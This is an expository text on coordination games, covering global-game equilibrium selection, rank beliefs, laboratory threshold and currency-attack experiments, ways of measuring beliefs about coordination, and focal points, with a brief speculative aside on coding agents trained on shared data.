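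Even a defence that speculators cannot observe can allow more than one equilibrium. In Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, a defender receives a private signal and decides, at the same moment as the speculators, whether to pay for a defence that cancels a fixed amount of attack. The defence is worth paying for only in middling cases, since a very weak regime falls anyway and a strong one survives without help. How often the defender acts depends on how aggressive the speculators are, and their aggressiveness depends on how much defence they expect, so more than one combination can be self-consistent.

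In Lukyanov and Yosifov's worked example, the shared prior is so vague that k is about 0.0004, far below the limit of 2.507. The game still has exactly three equilibria in which all speculators use the same cutoff. Speculators attack after signals below −0.94 in the first, −0.56 in the second and −0.41 in the third, and the defender is active in the first two. Lukyanov and Yosifov chose the numbers to prove that several equilibria can exist below the limit, so the example doesn't show how common this is. If the defender's cost is above about 0.93 of the value of survival and the other numbers are unchanged, the defender never acts and the equilibrium is unique again.

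A model can also give a unique prediction without any uncertainty about payoffs. Lukyanov and Yosifov cite Mitkov's *Private Sunspots in Games of Coordinated Attack* (2025), in which players privately receive "sunspots", random signals unrelated to anyone's payoff. These signals determine a single probability of coordination.

### Other small doubts can select other outcomes

Global games depart from common knowledge in one particular way. As the previous section noted, the shape of the noise can decide the outcome when players have more than two actions. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved a more general result that also applies to two-action games. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of strategies that are never a best response. When several actions are rationalizable and the range of possible payoffs is rich enough, each of them is the only rationalizable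 action under some beliefs very close to the original ones.

An example with two players and a prize of 15 shows how this can happen. Imagine a line of positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the two players always next to each other. The player at position 0 would have to pay to stay out, so she joins. A player anywhere else knows that the safe payment is 9. She gives a two-thirds chance to the other player being one step closer to 0 and a one-third chance to the other being one step further away. (These beliefs are correct if each neighbouring pair of positions is half as likely as the pair before it.)

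At position 1, joining is worth at least two thirds of 15, or 10, so the player joins. The player at position 2 can work this out and joins for the same reason, as does everyone after her. This includes the player at position 100, who knows that the safe payment is 9, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for a hundred levels. If the player at position 0 is instead offered more than 15 to play safe, she stays out. The player at position 1 then has at most a one-third chance of finding a partner, so she stays out too, and so does everyone after her.

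At position 100, the two versions are nearly indistinguishable, but they lead to opposite outcomes. The global game with the same payoffs selects the safe option. What reason is there to prefer the global game's version of the doubt?

### Believing oneself typical

Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, reply to this objection and to a more practical one. Several economists had complained that nobody can say what the noisy signals are in real life, so arguments about their precision have no basis. Morris and Shin answer that the result can rest directly on the beliefs that the noise was meant to produce. Yildiz, who co-wrote the 2007 objection, joined them for the published version, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016).

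The prediction depends on the players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability she gives to holding each place when the players are ordered from the most pessimistic about conditions to the most optimistic. Suppose every player without a dominant action has the same rank belief, and all of these players are certain of this. Suppose also that there are dominance regions at both ends, that payoffs add the effect of the others' actions to the effect of the state, and that some technical conditions hold. Then only one outcome survives elimination, in which each player takes the action that is best given the shared rank belief.

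A player who considers every rank equally likely thinks she is typical, and the cutoff is then the one that the uniform belief gives.

Rank beliefs also explain the line of positions. In the first version, each player thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is closer to the end where joining is dominant, so the cutoff is two thirds of 15, or 10. A safe payment of 9 is below that cutoff. In the second version, each player thinks there is only a one-third chance that the other is more willing to join, so the cutoff is 5. A typical player's cutoff is 7.5.

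Morris and Shin compare the players to a student who learns that she has a high test score but cares only about her rank in the class. If she thinks the test was probably easy, her score may not suggest a high rank, and may even suggest a low one. The equilibrium is unique when a player's high signal does not suggest that she ranks high among the players. There can be more than one equilibrium when it does, as it did for the player who saw 1.52 when the public signal was 0.4.

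This is a good reply to the complaint about literal noise. It only partly answers Weinstein and Yildiz, because their theorem still stands, but it does give a reason to favour the global-game answer when players are alike and none has reason to think the others bolder or more timid than herself. It does little to answer Angeletos and Werning, because when a price reveals the state precisely, a player with an unusual private signal has good reason to think she is not typical.

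### Tests with people

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran the currency-attack game in a laboratory and compared public with private information. According to an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), they recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and ran 25 sessions with 15 participants each, 13 with public information and 12 with private.

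In each session, 15 participants each made 160 choices between a safe option, which paid T, and a risky one, which paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. T was 20 in one half of a session and 50 in the other. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and the number of people needed fell as Y rose. In most sessions, the risky option paid only if at least ten people chose it when Y was 40, or at least five when Y was 60. In the public sessions, everyone saw Y. In the private ones, each participant saw a different number within 10 of Y. The instructions did not mention currencies or attacks, and participants learned the results after every ten choices.

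With public information, taking the risk and playing safe are both equilibria whenever Y lies between T and 76. With private information, the theory predicts a single cutoff. In the sessions with the requirements just described, risky choices began to succeed at these average values of Y, leaving out participants who had played before:

| | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant cutoff | 20 | 50 |
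| Observed, public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private information | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Cutoff under the uniform belief | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Unique equilibrium, private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Cutoff for players who never rely on others | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The theory correctly predicted that people would use cutoffs. On average, 92 per cent of first-time participants' strategies fitted one and avoided dominated choices. The cutoffs also moved in the predicted direction, rising with the safe payment and falling in sessions where fewer people had to take the risk.

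Behaviour was still consistent with public information, even though the game then has many equilibria. In 24 of 26 half-sessions with public information, a single value of Y separated the failures from the successes, compared with 9 of 24 with private information. Random errors in the private signals blur the boundary, which explains some of the difference. Groups with public information were also slightly more willing to take the risk, with thresholds about 2.5 points lower, and they earned more. An observer may therefore be able to predict what people will do even when the theory allows several equilibria.

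The predicted sizes are less accurate than the predicted directions. The observed thresholds are within four points of the uniform-belief cutoff when T = 20, but 9 to 11 points below it, and close to the efficient outcome, when T = 50. Everyone would gain if all took the risk whenever Y exceeded T. With public information, groups missed this gain in about a quarter of all situations when T was 20, but in only about 3.5 per cent when T was 50, compared with the 17.5 per cent that the uniform belief predicts for T = 50.

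The thresholds also give a rough idea of what participants believed. With T = 50, a player who cares about average payoffs and is indifferent at Y = 52.8 must be 95 per cent confident of success. Seven people are needed at that point, and the uniform belief gives a player who takes the risk only a 60 per cent chance of success. With T = 20, indifference at Y = 40.5 implies 49 per cent confidence. Ten people are needed there, and the uniform belief gives a 40 per cent chance of success.

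One simple belief fits both numbers. Suppose a participant thinks each of the other 14 will take the risk independently with a probability of about 0.6. She then sees a 94 per cent chance that at least six of them will, and a 49 per cent chance that at least nine will. Heinemann and colleagues likewise report that independent beliefs of this kind can explain the choices made with public information. Under such a belief, the number of other people taking the risk will probably be close to eight or nine, so a requirement of six looks nearly safe. The uniform belief leaves a substantial chance that almost nobody takes it. (These thresholds describe groups with some practice, so they are only a loose guide to any one person's beliefs.)

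The order of play mattered too. Groups that played T = 50 first had a threshold about five points lower at T = 20 than groups that played T = 20 first. The payoffs and the information about Y were the same, so the theory does not explain the difference. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that success in the easier game may have led participants to trust one another more.

Limited reasoning may explain part of the gap between the predicted and observed cutoffs. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not get past three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the investment game of the previous section, with a noise level of 0.1, three rounds of elimination still leave the choice undecided for every signal between 0.245 and 0.755. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a global game to build a statistical model of coups but acknowledge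 that laboratory support for the theory's predictions is limited. They cite work by Helland and others in which models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often fit better. For a new group of people, then, the global-game cutoff is more useful for predicting which way behaviour will shift when payoffs change than how much risk the group will take.

### Agents trained on overlapping data

None of this work concerns AI systems, so applying it to them requires interpretation. Two language models trained on much of the same text may start a task with similar expectations, which are closest to what the theory calls a common prior. Each model's private signal would be the information in its own task, such as its half of a program.

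Suppose the two coding agents deciding whether to convert to a new data format are both unsure how much the old format is worth keeping. A well-known guide comparing the formats would be a public signal if each agent expected the other to know it and to expect the same in return. If the guide were informative enough compared with what the agents could see in their own code, both converting and both keeping the old format could be equilibria, and the payoffs would not determine which occurred.

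Shared training data can also give agents the same errors without giving them a public signal. Suppose both agents overrate the old format because they learned from the same misleading posts, and neither can separate that error from the rest of its estimate. Each still considers itself typical, with no reason to think its estimate is higher or lower than the other's, so the cutoff stays unique, but both agents will be wrong in the same direction. If each instead believed that the other was probably more willing to convert, and both were certain of this pattern, they would convert at safe payments somewhat above 7.5, like the players in the first line of positions.

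## How can a person's belief that coordination will succeed be measured?

The group thresholds in the currency-attack experiment are only a loose guide to what any one person believed. To measure individual beliefs, Heinemann and colleagues ran sessions of the threshold game in 2003 and estimated each participant's certainty equivalent, the sure payment she values as much as the chance to join.

### A list of sure payments

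Each participant saw a list of ten threshold games with a prize of 15 euros and a sure payment that rose from 1.50 to 15 euros in steps of 1.50. She chose in each game whether to join or take the sure payment. Someone who joins when the sure payment is 6 euros or less and takes the payment when it is 7.50 euros or more has a certainty equivalent between 6 and 7.50 euros.

A participant filled in three such lists, each with a different K. Heinemann and colleagues chose the thresholds so that a player who joined needed a third, two thirds or all of the others to join too:

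| Group size (N) | K if a third of the others must join | K if two thirds must join | K if all must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

A fourth list had the same sure payments but replaced the game with the die lottery from the first section, which paid 15 euros with a probability of two thirds. It measured how a participant valued a known risk that didn't depend on anyone else.

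Participants learned no results until they had made all 40 choices. Heinemann and colleagues wanted to measure people's initial choices, because earlier experiments had shown that a group's later behavior often depends on how it starts. At the end, the computer picked one of the 40 choices at random and paid each participant for that one, plus 5 euros for turning up.

The sessions had 146 participants in Frankfurt and 28 in Barcelona, most of them business and economics students. Heinemann, Scivos and Stein also ran the lists on paper, with payoffs at 40 per cent of the originals, with 86 people in Cologne at a meeting of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In all three places, at least about nine in ten participants switched at most once in each list, from joining to playing safe, so nearly everyone had a clear switching point.

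### From a switching point to a probability

If a player cares only about average payoffs, we can infer her belief from the point at which she switches, using the cutoff formula from the first section. If she switches at 6, she acts as if her probability of success, q, were 6/15, or 0.4.

Many people dislike risk. In Frankfurt, 49 per cent preferred a sure 9 euros to a lottery worth 10 on average. A person who dislikes risk may play safe even though she thinks success is likely, and the simple formula would then underestimate her belief in success. Frankfurt participants who took the lottery at one more step of its list also joined, on average, at about half a step more in the games.

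The correction is to find the lottery that has the same certainty equivalent as the game. If a 57 per cent chance of 15 euros is worth exactly 6 to someone, and so is joining, then she treats joining as a 57 per cent chance. The experiment had only one lottery, so Heinemann and colleagues assumed a formula for how people value money,

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If L is the participant's certainty equivalent for the lottery, α solves

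1 − e^(−αL) = (2/3)·(1 − e^(−15α)).

If Z is her switching point in the game, her probability of success is

q = (1 − e^(−αZ))/(1 − e^(−15α)).

Suppose a participant values the lottery at 7.50. The first equation then holds when α is about 0.092, because e^(−7.5α) is 1/2, e^(−15α) is 1/4, and 1 − 1/2 is two thirds of 1 − 1/4. If she switches at 6 in the game, the second equation gives 0.426/0.75, or about 0.57, compared with 0.4 from the simple formula. Heinemann and colleagues tried another common formula for u and got about the same results.

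Because the sure payment rises in steps, the estimate is imprecise. If this participant takes the lottery at 7.50 but not at 9, and joins at 6 but not at 7.50, we can conclude only that her probability of success is at least 0.47 when the sure payment is 6 and at most 0.67 when it is 7.50. These bounds also describe beliefs about two different games, because a change in the sure payment applies to everyone in the group. In a questionnaire, 84 per cent of participants said they expected others to have a switching point too, so they should expect fewer people to join as the sure payment rises.

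### Beliefs and actual success

The participant in this example is close to the average member of a Frankfurt group of ten. The average member chose the lottery over sure payments of up to 7.50, and joined for sure payments of up to 9, 6 or 4.50, depending on K (all rounded to the steps of the lists). The table converts these switching points into probabilities and compares them with the chance that a person who joined would have succeeded, given how often the other Frankfurt participants joined at the same sure payment.

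| Needed (K of 10) | Joins up to | Probability if she ignores risk | Probability corrected for risk aversion | Actual chance for a joiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Below 0.01 |

She underestimates the chance of success when few people have to join and greatly overestimates it when everyone must. The individual data from Frankfurt show the same pattern. When a third of the others had to join, 46 per cent of participants underestimated their chance of success and 23 per cent overestimated it. When all of the others had to join, 14 per cent underestimated it and 70 per cent overestimated it.

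People did respond to the threshold, but much less than they should have. If each of nine others joins independently with a probability of 0.6, the chance that enough of them join is 0.97 for K = 4, 0.48 for K = 7 and 0.01 for K = 10. Under the uniform belief, that chance falls less steeply, from 0.70 to 0.40 to 0.10. The corrected probabilities in the table fall less than in either case.

In the currency-attack game, a belief that each other person joins independently with a probability of about 0.6 explained the groups' thresholds. No belief of that kind explains these numbers. To arrive at 0.75, 0.57 and 0.45, the average participant would have to think that each of the others joins with a probability of 0.39 when four people must join, 0.63 when seven must and 0.92 when all ten must. People should be more reluctant to join when more of them are needed, yet for two thirds of participants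 the implied probability rose with the number required. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that people do not derive their belief about whether the group will succeed from beliefs about what each member will do.

In an earlier draft, Heinemann and colleagues suggested that people act as if the group were as likely to succeed as a single person is to join. This would also explain why group size had no clear effect on people's switching points when the share of others who had to join stayed the same. In Frankfurt, with a sure payment of 1.50, four randomly chosen participants would all have joined 37 per cent of the time, but ten would have done so only 2 per cent of the time.

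### Predicting what groups do

Heinemann and colleagues calculated how often groups drawn at random from their participants would succeed in these games. When a third of the others had to join and the sure payment was 7.50 or less, the chance of success was at least 95 per cent in every city. When everyone had to join and the sure payment was 7.50 or more, it was at most 7 per cent. In 43 per cent of the games, an observer could predict success or failure with an error rate below 5 per cent without knowing the players' city.

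The chance of success is much harder to predict in the middle cases, where a player most needs to know it. With seven players, a threshold of five and a sure payment of 7.50, it was 13 per cent in Frankfurt, 68 per cent in Cologne and 83 per cent in Barcelona. Small differences in how many individuals join produce large differences in how many groups succeed. Whenever the Frankfurt estimate was between 5 and 95 per cent, it differed from the Cologne figure by more than 5 points.

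The version of the study published in 2009 concludes that Nash equilibria cannot describe this behaviour. In the two equilibria without randomising, either everyone joins or nobody does, but about half of the Frankfurt participants joined when N = 10, K = 7 and the sure payment was 6. There is also an equilibrium in which players randomise, which requires joining and playing safe to be equally good. A higher sure payment must therefore come with a higher chance of success, so each player must be more likely to join. As the sure payment rises from 3 to 9, this probability rises from about 47 to 65 per cent, whereas a curve that Heinemann and colleagues fitted to the Frankfurt choices falls from 88 to 33 per cent.

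Global games did better. Earlier work had assumed values for a global game's parameters, such as the amount of noise, but the 2009 article estimated them from the choices. Two models described the choices well, one in which players have private information about the payoffs and one in which they have private information about their own aversion to risk. When these private differences are large enough to matter, people facing the same sure payment choose differently, and the share who join falls gradually as the payment rises.

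The theory fits well, but participants may not have reasoned as it describes. They all saw the same payoffs, so the first model is convenient but cannot be literally true. The second is more plausible as a literal description, because participants did differ in their aversion to risk and could not see one another's.

Most participants would also have done better by following the uniform-belief cutoff than by making their own choices, given their aversion to risk and what the others in their city did. This was true of 78 per cent of participants in Frankfurt, 65 per cent in Barcelona and 88 per cent in Cologne. The cutoff is good advice for one player among strangers, but someone who could advise the whole group should tell everyone to join.

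### Separating belief from attitude

A switching point might reflect more than belief and aversion to risk, because many people dislike ambiguity (unknown odds) and some may dislike depending on other people's choices. Heinemann and colleagues acknowledged that their probabilities mix belief with any such dislike. The sure payment is also part of the game, so changing it changes what the other players do. A switching point therefore measures belief only in the one game where the player is indifferent.

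Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, designed an experiment to deal with both problems. They ran it in Berlin with 228 participants, in sessions of 12. One of its two games was a stag hunt with these payoffs in euros for a player:

| | The other chooses L | The other chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Choose L | 20 | 15 |
| Choose R | 5 | 25 |

A player who cares about average payoffs should choose R if she thinks the other player is more than 60% likely to choose R. The second game, called an entry game, has the same possible payoffs, but each action pays its higher amount when the other player chooses differently.

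In each game, participants first chose an action and then estimated how many of ten other people in the room would choose R. Finally, they named a price for each of the two actions, which was the lowest sum they would accept instead of playing it. The computer drew a random sum of up to 30 euros. If the sum was at least as high as the price, the participant received the sum, and otherwise she played. Her price affected whether she received the sum but not how large it was, so she had no reason to misstate it. The price also had no effect on the other player, unlike the sure payment in a threshold game.

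For comparison, participants priced lotteries with the same payoffs and known odds, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They also priced lotteries with hidden odds and estimated those odds.

Bruttel and colleagues describe the value of an action as

(π + a)·u(high) + (1 − π − a)·u(low) − d,

where π is the player's stated probability of getting the higher payoff. The number a measures optimism, which is the extra weight she puts on the better result beyond what she says she believes. The number d is a fixed dislike of the source of the uncertainty, whatever the odds. Two prices are enough to find both numbers, because whatever makes the higher payoff more likely after one action makes it less likely after the other.

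Suppose a participant does not mind risk, chooses R in the stag hunt and thinks the other player will choose R with a probability of 0.7. On average, R is worth 19 to her and L is worth 16.50. If she asks for 17 to give up R and 16 to give up L, then

19 + 20a − d = 17 and 16.5 − 5a − d = 16.

The solution is a = −0.06 and d = 0.80. She acts as if the chance were 0.64 and gives up 80 cents just to avoid the game. For real participants, Bruttel and colleagues used the prices of the lotteries with known odds to account for risk aversion.

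Optimism depended on the game, so the typical participant had no fixed like or dislike of playing against a person. Median optimism was −0.065 in the stag hunt, where 73 people were pessimistic and 41 optimistic, and +0.214 in the entry game, where 26 were pessimistic and 92 optimistic. In the lotteries with hidden odds, the median was zero.

The evidence for pessimism in the stag hunt is weaker than the evidence for optimism in the entry game. Whether this pessimism differs from attitudes towards hidden odds depends on the statistical test and the sample. The main analysis also excludes 102 of the 228 participants because their answers were inconsistent, which suggests that many people found the pricing task confusing.

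If the same pessimism affects the threshold game, the method of Heinemann and colleagues makes people look slightly more doubtful than they are. Pessimism therefore cannot explain why the study's participants overestimated success when everyone had to join, because correcting for it would make the overestimate larger.

Their list of sure payments is also less useful in games where joining does not become more attractive as others join. Bruttel and colleagues cite work by Chierchia and others, who used such lists for stag hunts, where joining does become more attractive, and for entry games, where it does not. Most people switched between the sure payment and the game once in stag hunts but several times in entry games, and someone who switches back and forth has no single certainty equivalent.

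### Asking directly

The obvious alternative is to ask people how likely they think success is and pay them for accuracy. The payment has to reward honesty, and a formula that does this is called a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability r receives

R·[1 − (1 − r)²] if coordination succeeds, and R·(1 − r²) if it fails.

If she really believes the probability is p, her average payment is

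R·[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²].

The slope of this expression in r is 2R(p − r). It is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so her average payment is highest when she reports p.

With R = 15 and a true belief of 0.4, an honest report pays 9.60 if coordination succeeds and 12.60 if it fails, or 11.40 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 11.25 either way. Someone who dislikes risk may accept a slightly lower average payment for more certainty, and so report a number closer to 0.5. The participant from the earlier example, who valued the lottery at 7.50, would do best by reporting about 0.44.

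Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule (2013) removes this problem in theory by making the score the chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who believes the probability is 0.4 has a 76 per cent chance of winning if they report 0.4 and a 75 per cent chance if they report 0.5. Since the only possible results are the prize and nothing, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

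People still misreport under this rule. Bruttel and colleagues cite experiments by Danz and others in which reports shifted towards the middle, but only when participants had seen the numbers behind the incentives. This may be because, as in the example, a report that is wrong by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only one point. Bruttel and colleagues therefore told participants that honesty was in their interest and explained the formula only to those who asked.

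Heinemann and colleagues chose not to ask participants for their beliefs, partly because asking for a probability assumes people have one, whereas their choices could turn out to be inconsistent with any probability. They also describe an intermediate method, in which participants choose between the game and lotteries with different chances of winning. If the game and the lotteries both pay either 15 or nothing, risk aversion doesn't affect the choice, and the lottery at which a participant switches directly gives the probability she assigns to coordination succeeding. They preferred separate lists because they also wanted to measure risk aversion.

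### Problems with asking

Paying participants for both the game and their stated beliefs lets them hedge, or insure one payment with the other. Suppose a participant joins a threshold game with a prize of 15 and also receives a quadratic score with R = 15. If she reports that success is impossible, the score pays her 15 when the group fails, and the game pays her 15 when it succeeds. She collects exactly 15 either way, so researchers cannot infer her belief from her report. Both experiments prevent hedging by paying for only one randomly chosen decision.

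A question about other people's choices may also change how a person plays afterwards. Someone who had looked only at her own payoffs may start to think about what the others will do. Asking for the choice first, as Bruttel and colleagues did, prevents this in the first game but not in the second, which participants reached after answering questions about the first. The order of the two games made no detectable difference, but everyone answered the belief questions, so that comparison can't show whether the questions changed how people played. An experimenter would need a second group that played the same games without them.

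Earlier choices can affect later ones even when nobody asks about beliefs. In their earlier draft, Heinemann and colleagues report that participants who began with the easiest threshold game and finished with the lottery had higher switching points in both tasks. Because the lottery choices are used to correct for risk aversion, such a shift would also change the probabilities computed from them.

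A stated belief predicts behaviour only if people act on it, which can be checked by seeing whether they choose the best response to it. In the Berlin stag hunt, for example, that means choosing R when they expect more than six of the ten others to do so. Risk aversion complicates this check, because a cautious player may sensibly want more than 60 per cent confidence before choosing R. A related check on the Berlin data compares people's choices with the prices they put on each action. Among 228 participants, there were 45 cases in the stag hunt and 63 in the entry game where people put a lower price on the action they had chosen than on the one they had rejected.

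Heinemann and colleagues also tested the link between belief and choice by fitting a model in which people form a belief about success and then usually choose the better option given that belief. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.69 to the choices Frankfurt participants made. A simpler model, which predicted choices directly from payoffs and personal traits, without beliefs, assigned them 0.71. In Cologne the two models were almost equal, at 0.669 with beliefs and 0.667 without.

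## How do people agree on one of many equally good options?

Every option in a matching problem is worth the same, so players can't learn anything from the payoffs about what others will choose. This differs from the threshold game, where a higher safe payment makes everyone less willing to join.

As the first section noted, a player who also ignores the names of the n options matches with probability 1/n. Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy guarantees her a higher probability, because if the other player picks at random, every option has the same chance of matching.

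When two players choose between two options and ignore the options' names, they are no better at matching than at differing. Suppose two people each call heads or tails and win if they call the same side. Swapping the names on one player's coin turns this into a game they win by calling different sides. Players who ignore the names win either game half the time. Real people match much more often than that because most of them call heads. This habit doesn't help two people who need to differ, since neither knows which of them should call tails.

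### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people match each other's choices by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place or time. Many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. Many other places and times would have worked just as well, but few would have come to mind as readily for both people.

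A focal point works best when no other option stands out as much. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, describe a game in which two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win if the numbers match. If both choose at random, they win 1 per cent of the time. People often choose 1, 50 or 100. If everyone chose one of these three numbers, and each was equally popular, two people would still match only a third of the time.

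In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea by asking two groups the same open questions. People in one group could answer however they liked. The experimenters paired each person in the other group with a random partner in the room, never revealed who it was, and asked everyone to try to match their partner's answers.

The usual measure of success is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn people give the same answer. If N people answer and m_j of them give answer j, the agreement rate is

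Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose ten people each name a flower, and six say rose, three say daisy and one says tulip. Each of the six can pair with five others who agree, and each of the three with two others. The agreement rate is therefore (6·5 + 3·2 + 1·0)/(10·9) = 36/90, or 0.4. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers sometimes multiply the rate by the number of options, so that 1 is what random choice would give on average.

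*Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) lists the most common answers to four of Mehta and colleagues' questions. The agreement rates below are estimates from those lists, which leave out the rarer answers.

| Task | Top answers, free choice | Top answers, trying to match | Agreement rate, free choice | Agreement rate, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14% | Rose 67%, daisy 13% | About 0.17 | About 0.47 |
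| Name a colour | Blue 39%, red 33% | Red 59%, blue 28% | About 0.28 | About 0.43 |
| Name a year | 1971 8%, 1990 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11% | At most 0.05 | About 0.39 |
| Name a positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% | At most 0.05 | About 0.21 |

People gave the same answer much more often when they were trying to match, and the improvement was largest on questions where their answers varied most when they weren't trying. For example, about one pair in five would have named the same positive number when trying to match, even though there are infinitely many to choose from.

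Ballestero and colleagues recently repeated the design with questions such as naming a letter or a city, and added a group whose members earned a reward for giving a different answer from their partner's. Across the questions, people agreed 31 per cent of the time when they wanted to match and 3.5 per cent of the time when they wanted to differ. People can therefore make their answers more or less likely to match, although two people who want to match still fail most of the time.

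### Three ways to stand out

Mehta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of salience, or ways in which an option can stand out. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to her mind when she has no reason to match anyone. It has secondary salience if she expects it to come to the other player's mind. It has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out and both players are likely to think of that rule. An option can have Schelling salience even if neither player would have chosen it for its own sake.

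"Rose" was already the most common answer when people weren't trying to match each other, so those who were trying could have chosen it by saying whatever came to mind, by guessing what would come to others' minds, or by looking for the most typical flower.

The answers about numbers are more informative. Fewer than 5 per cent of people named 1 when they could say anything, but 40 per cent did when they were trying to match. This looks like Schelling salience, because few people seem to think of 1 first or have it as a favourite, but it is the smallest positive whole number and the one from which counting starts. When trying to match on a year, people seem to have dropped answers that meant something only to themselves. The most common answer when they could name any year was 1971, which may have been the birth year of many of the students, and someone trying to match a stranger has good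 reason to avoid her own.

The choice of colour is harder to explain. When people were free to name any colour, slightly more said blue than red, so a player who knew exactly what came to other people's minds would have said blue. But most people who were trying to match others said red. They may have misjudged what others would think of first or followed a rule that puts red ahead of the other colours, and it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

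### Why choose an option because it stands out?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that salience gives a rational player no reason to choose anything. Suppose "rose" stands out to both players, Ann and Bob, and this is common knowledge. Ann should say "rose" only if she expects Bob to say it, but Bob should say it only if he expects Ann to, and so on. Neither ever finds a reason to say "rose" that doesn't depend on the other already having one.

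There are two main explanations of how people escape this regress. The first is that they reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k theory, a level-0 player says whatever comes to mind without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player expects to meet a level-0 player and chooses the best response. A level-2 player expects to meet a level-1 player, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects to meet a mixture of the lower levels.

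In the flower question, 35 per cent of level-0 players say "rose", more than say anything else. A level-1 player who knows this always says "rose", and so does everyone at higher levels. So one step of reasoning can turn a small lead in what comes to mind into near-complete agreement. Geurts defends this kind of answer to Gilbert, arguing that people do stop reasoning after a limited number of steps and that it is rational for each of them to take that into account.

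The second explanation is team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what the other will do?" and then plays her part in the best plan for the pair. In Hi-lo, the game from the first section in which matching on one option pays 10 and matching on the other pays 1, the best plan is for both to choose the higher-paying option. When all the options pay the same, the best plan is a rule that both players can find and that leaves only one option.

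Team reasoning fits how many people understand their own cooperation. It also departs further from standard game theory, in which each player chooses the best response to what she expects the others to do. A team reasoner can decide on the plan without first predicting the other player's choice, but she needs some confidence that the other player is thinking about the problem in the same way.

### Amsterdam and Nottingham

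The two explanations often predict the same choice, so testing them requires questions where their predictions differ. Suppose the options are Hawaii, Barbados, Mauritius and Rotterdam. Few people asked to pick a place would choose Rotterdam, and few would guess that somebody else had. But it is the only option that isn't a tropical island. Two people who look for the odd one out will both choose it, while two people who choose among the islands at random will match only a third of the time.

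Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, each with 14 questions. Participants were told to pick an option, to guess what another person would choose, or to coordinate with another person. If people coordinate by reasoning in levels, their answers when coordinating should resemble the picks or the guesses. If they reason as a team, they may choose an option that few people pick or guess, as long as it is easy to single out.

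The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Aharon and colleagues, who put the same questions to language models, also used one of those models to sort the human answers by what made each option stand out. People in Amsterdam tended to choose extreme options when picking or guessing, but when trying to coordinate, they shifted towards odd ones out and matched more often. People in Nottingham made little use of such odd ones out.

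Bardsley and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. This is plausible, but comparing the two cities doesn't show which part of the context matters, because both the questions and the people differed.

Suppose two players each choose one of three options without knowing the other's choice. If they match, each gets 10 for either of the first two options or 9 for the third, and if they don't match, they get nothing. If nothing else distinguishes the first two options, players who both aim for 10 match half the time and get 5 on average. If both choose the third option, they get 9 for certain, so that is the best plan for a team. But a player who thinks the other will choose at random expects an average of about 3.33 from either of the first two options and only 3 from the third, so she aims for 10. If the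 third option paid 11, both ways of reasoning would lead to it.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) used games with this structure in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*. Two of the three equilibria were equivalent, and the third was always the best plan for a team. Team reasoning was more common when the third equilibrium divided the money more equally than the others. It was less common when both players would have earned more at either of the other two, as in the example with 9. People may find it hard to give up a visibly higher payoff, even though aiming for it makes them less likely to match.

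Some of the evidence for team reasoning might have a simpler explanation. A player who expects the other to choose at random also picks the better option in Hi-lo. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which this explanation and team reasoning predict different choices. The results did not fit the simpler explanation, but they do not rule out a version of level-k theory in which the lowest-level players follow labels.

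### When interests differ slightly

In all of Mehta and colleagues' questions, players cared only about matching. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) compared such games with ones in which players still want to match, but each does slightly better if they match on a different option. Labels that stood out often led people to the same choice when the payoffs were equal, but were much less effective when the payoffs were even minutely unequal.

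This is surprising, because a small difference in money gives a player very little reason to ignore a label. Suppose Ann and Bob again call heads or tails. If both call heads, Ann gets 10 euros and Bob gets 10.10. If both call tails, Ann gets 10.10 and Bob gets 10. If they differ, both get nothing. Ann should call heads if she thinks the probability that Bob will do so is at least 10.10/20.10, or about 50.2 per cent. If she were even modestly confident that Bob would follow the label, the ten cents would not change her choice.

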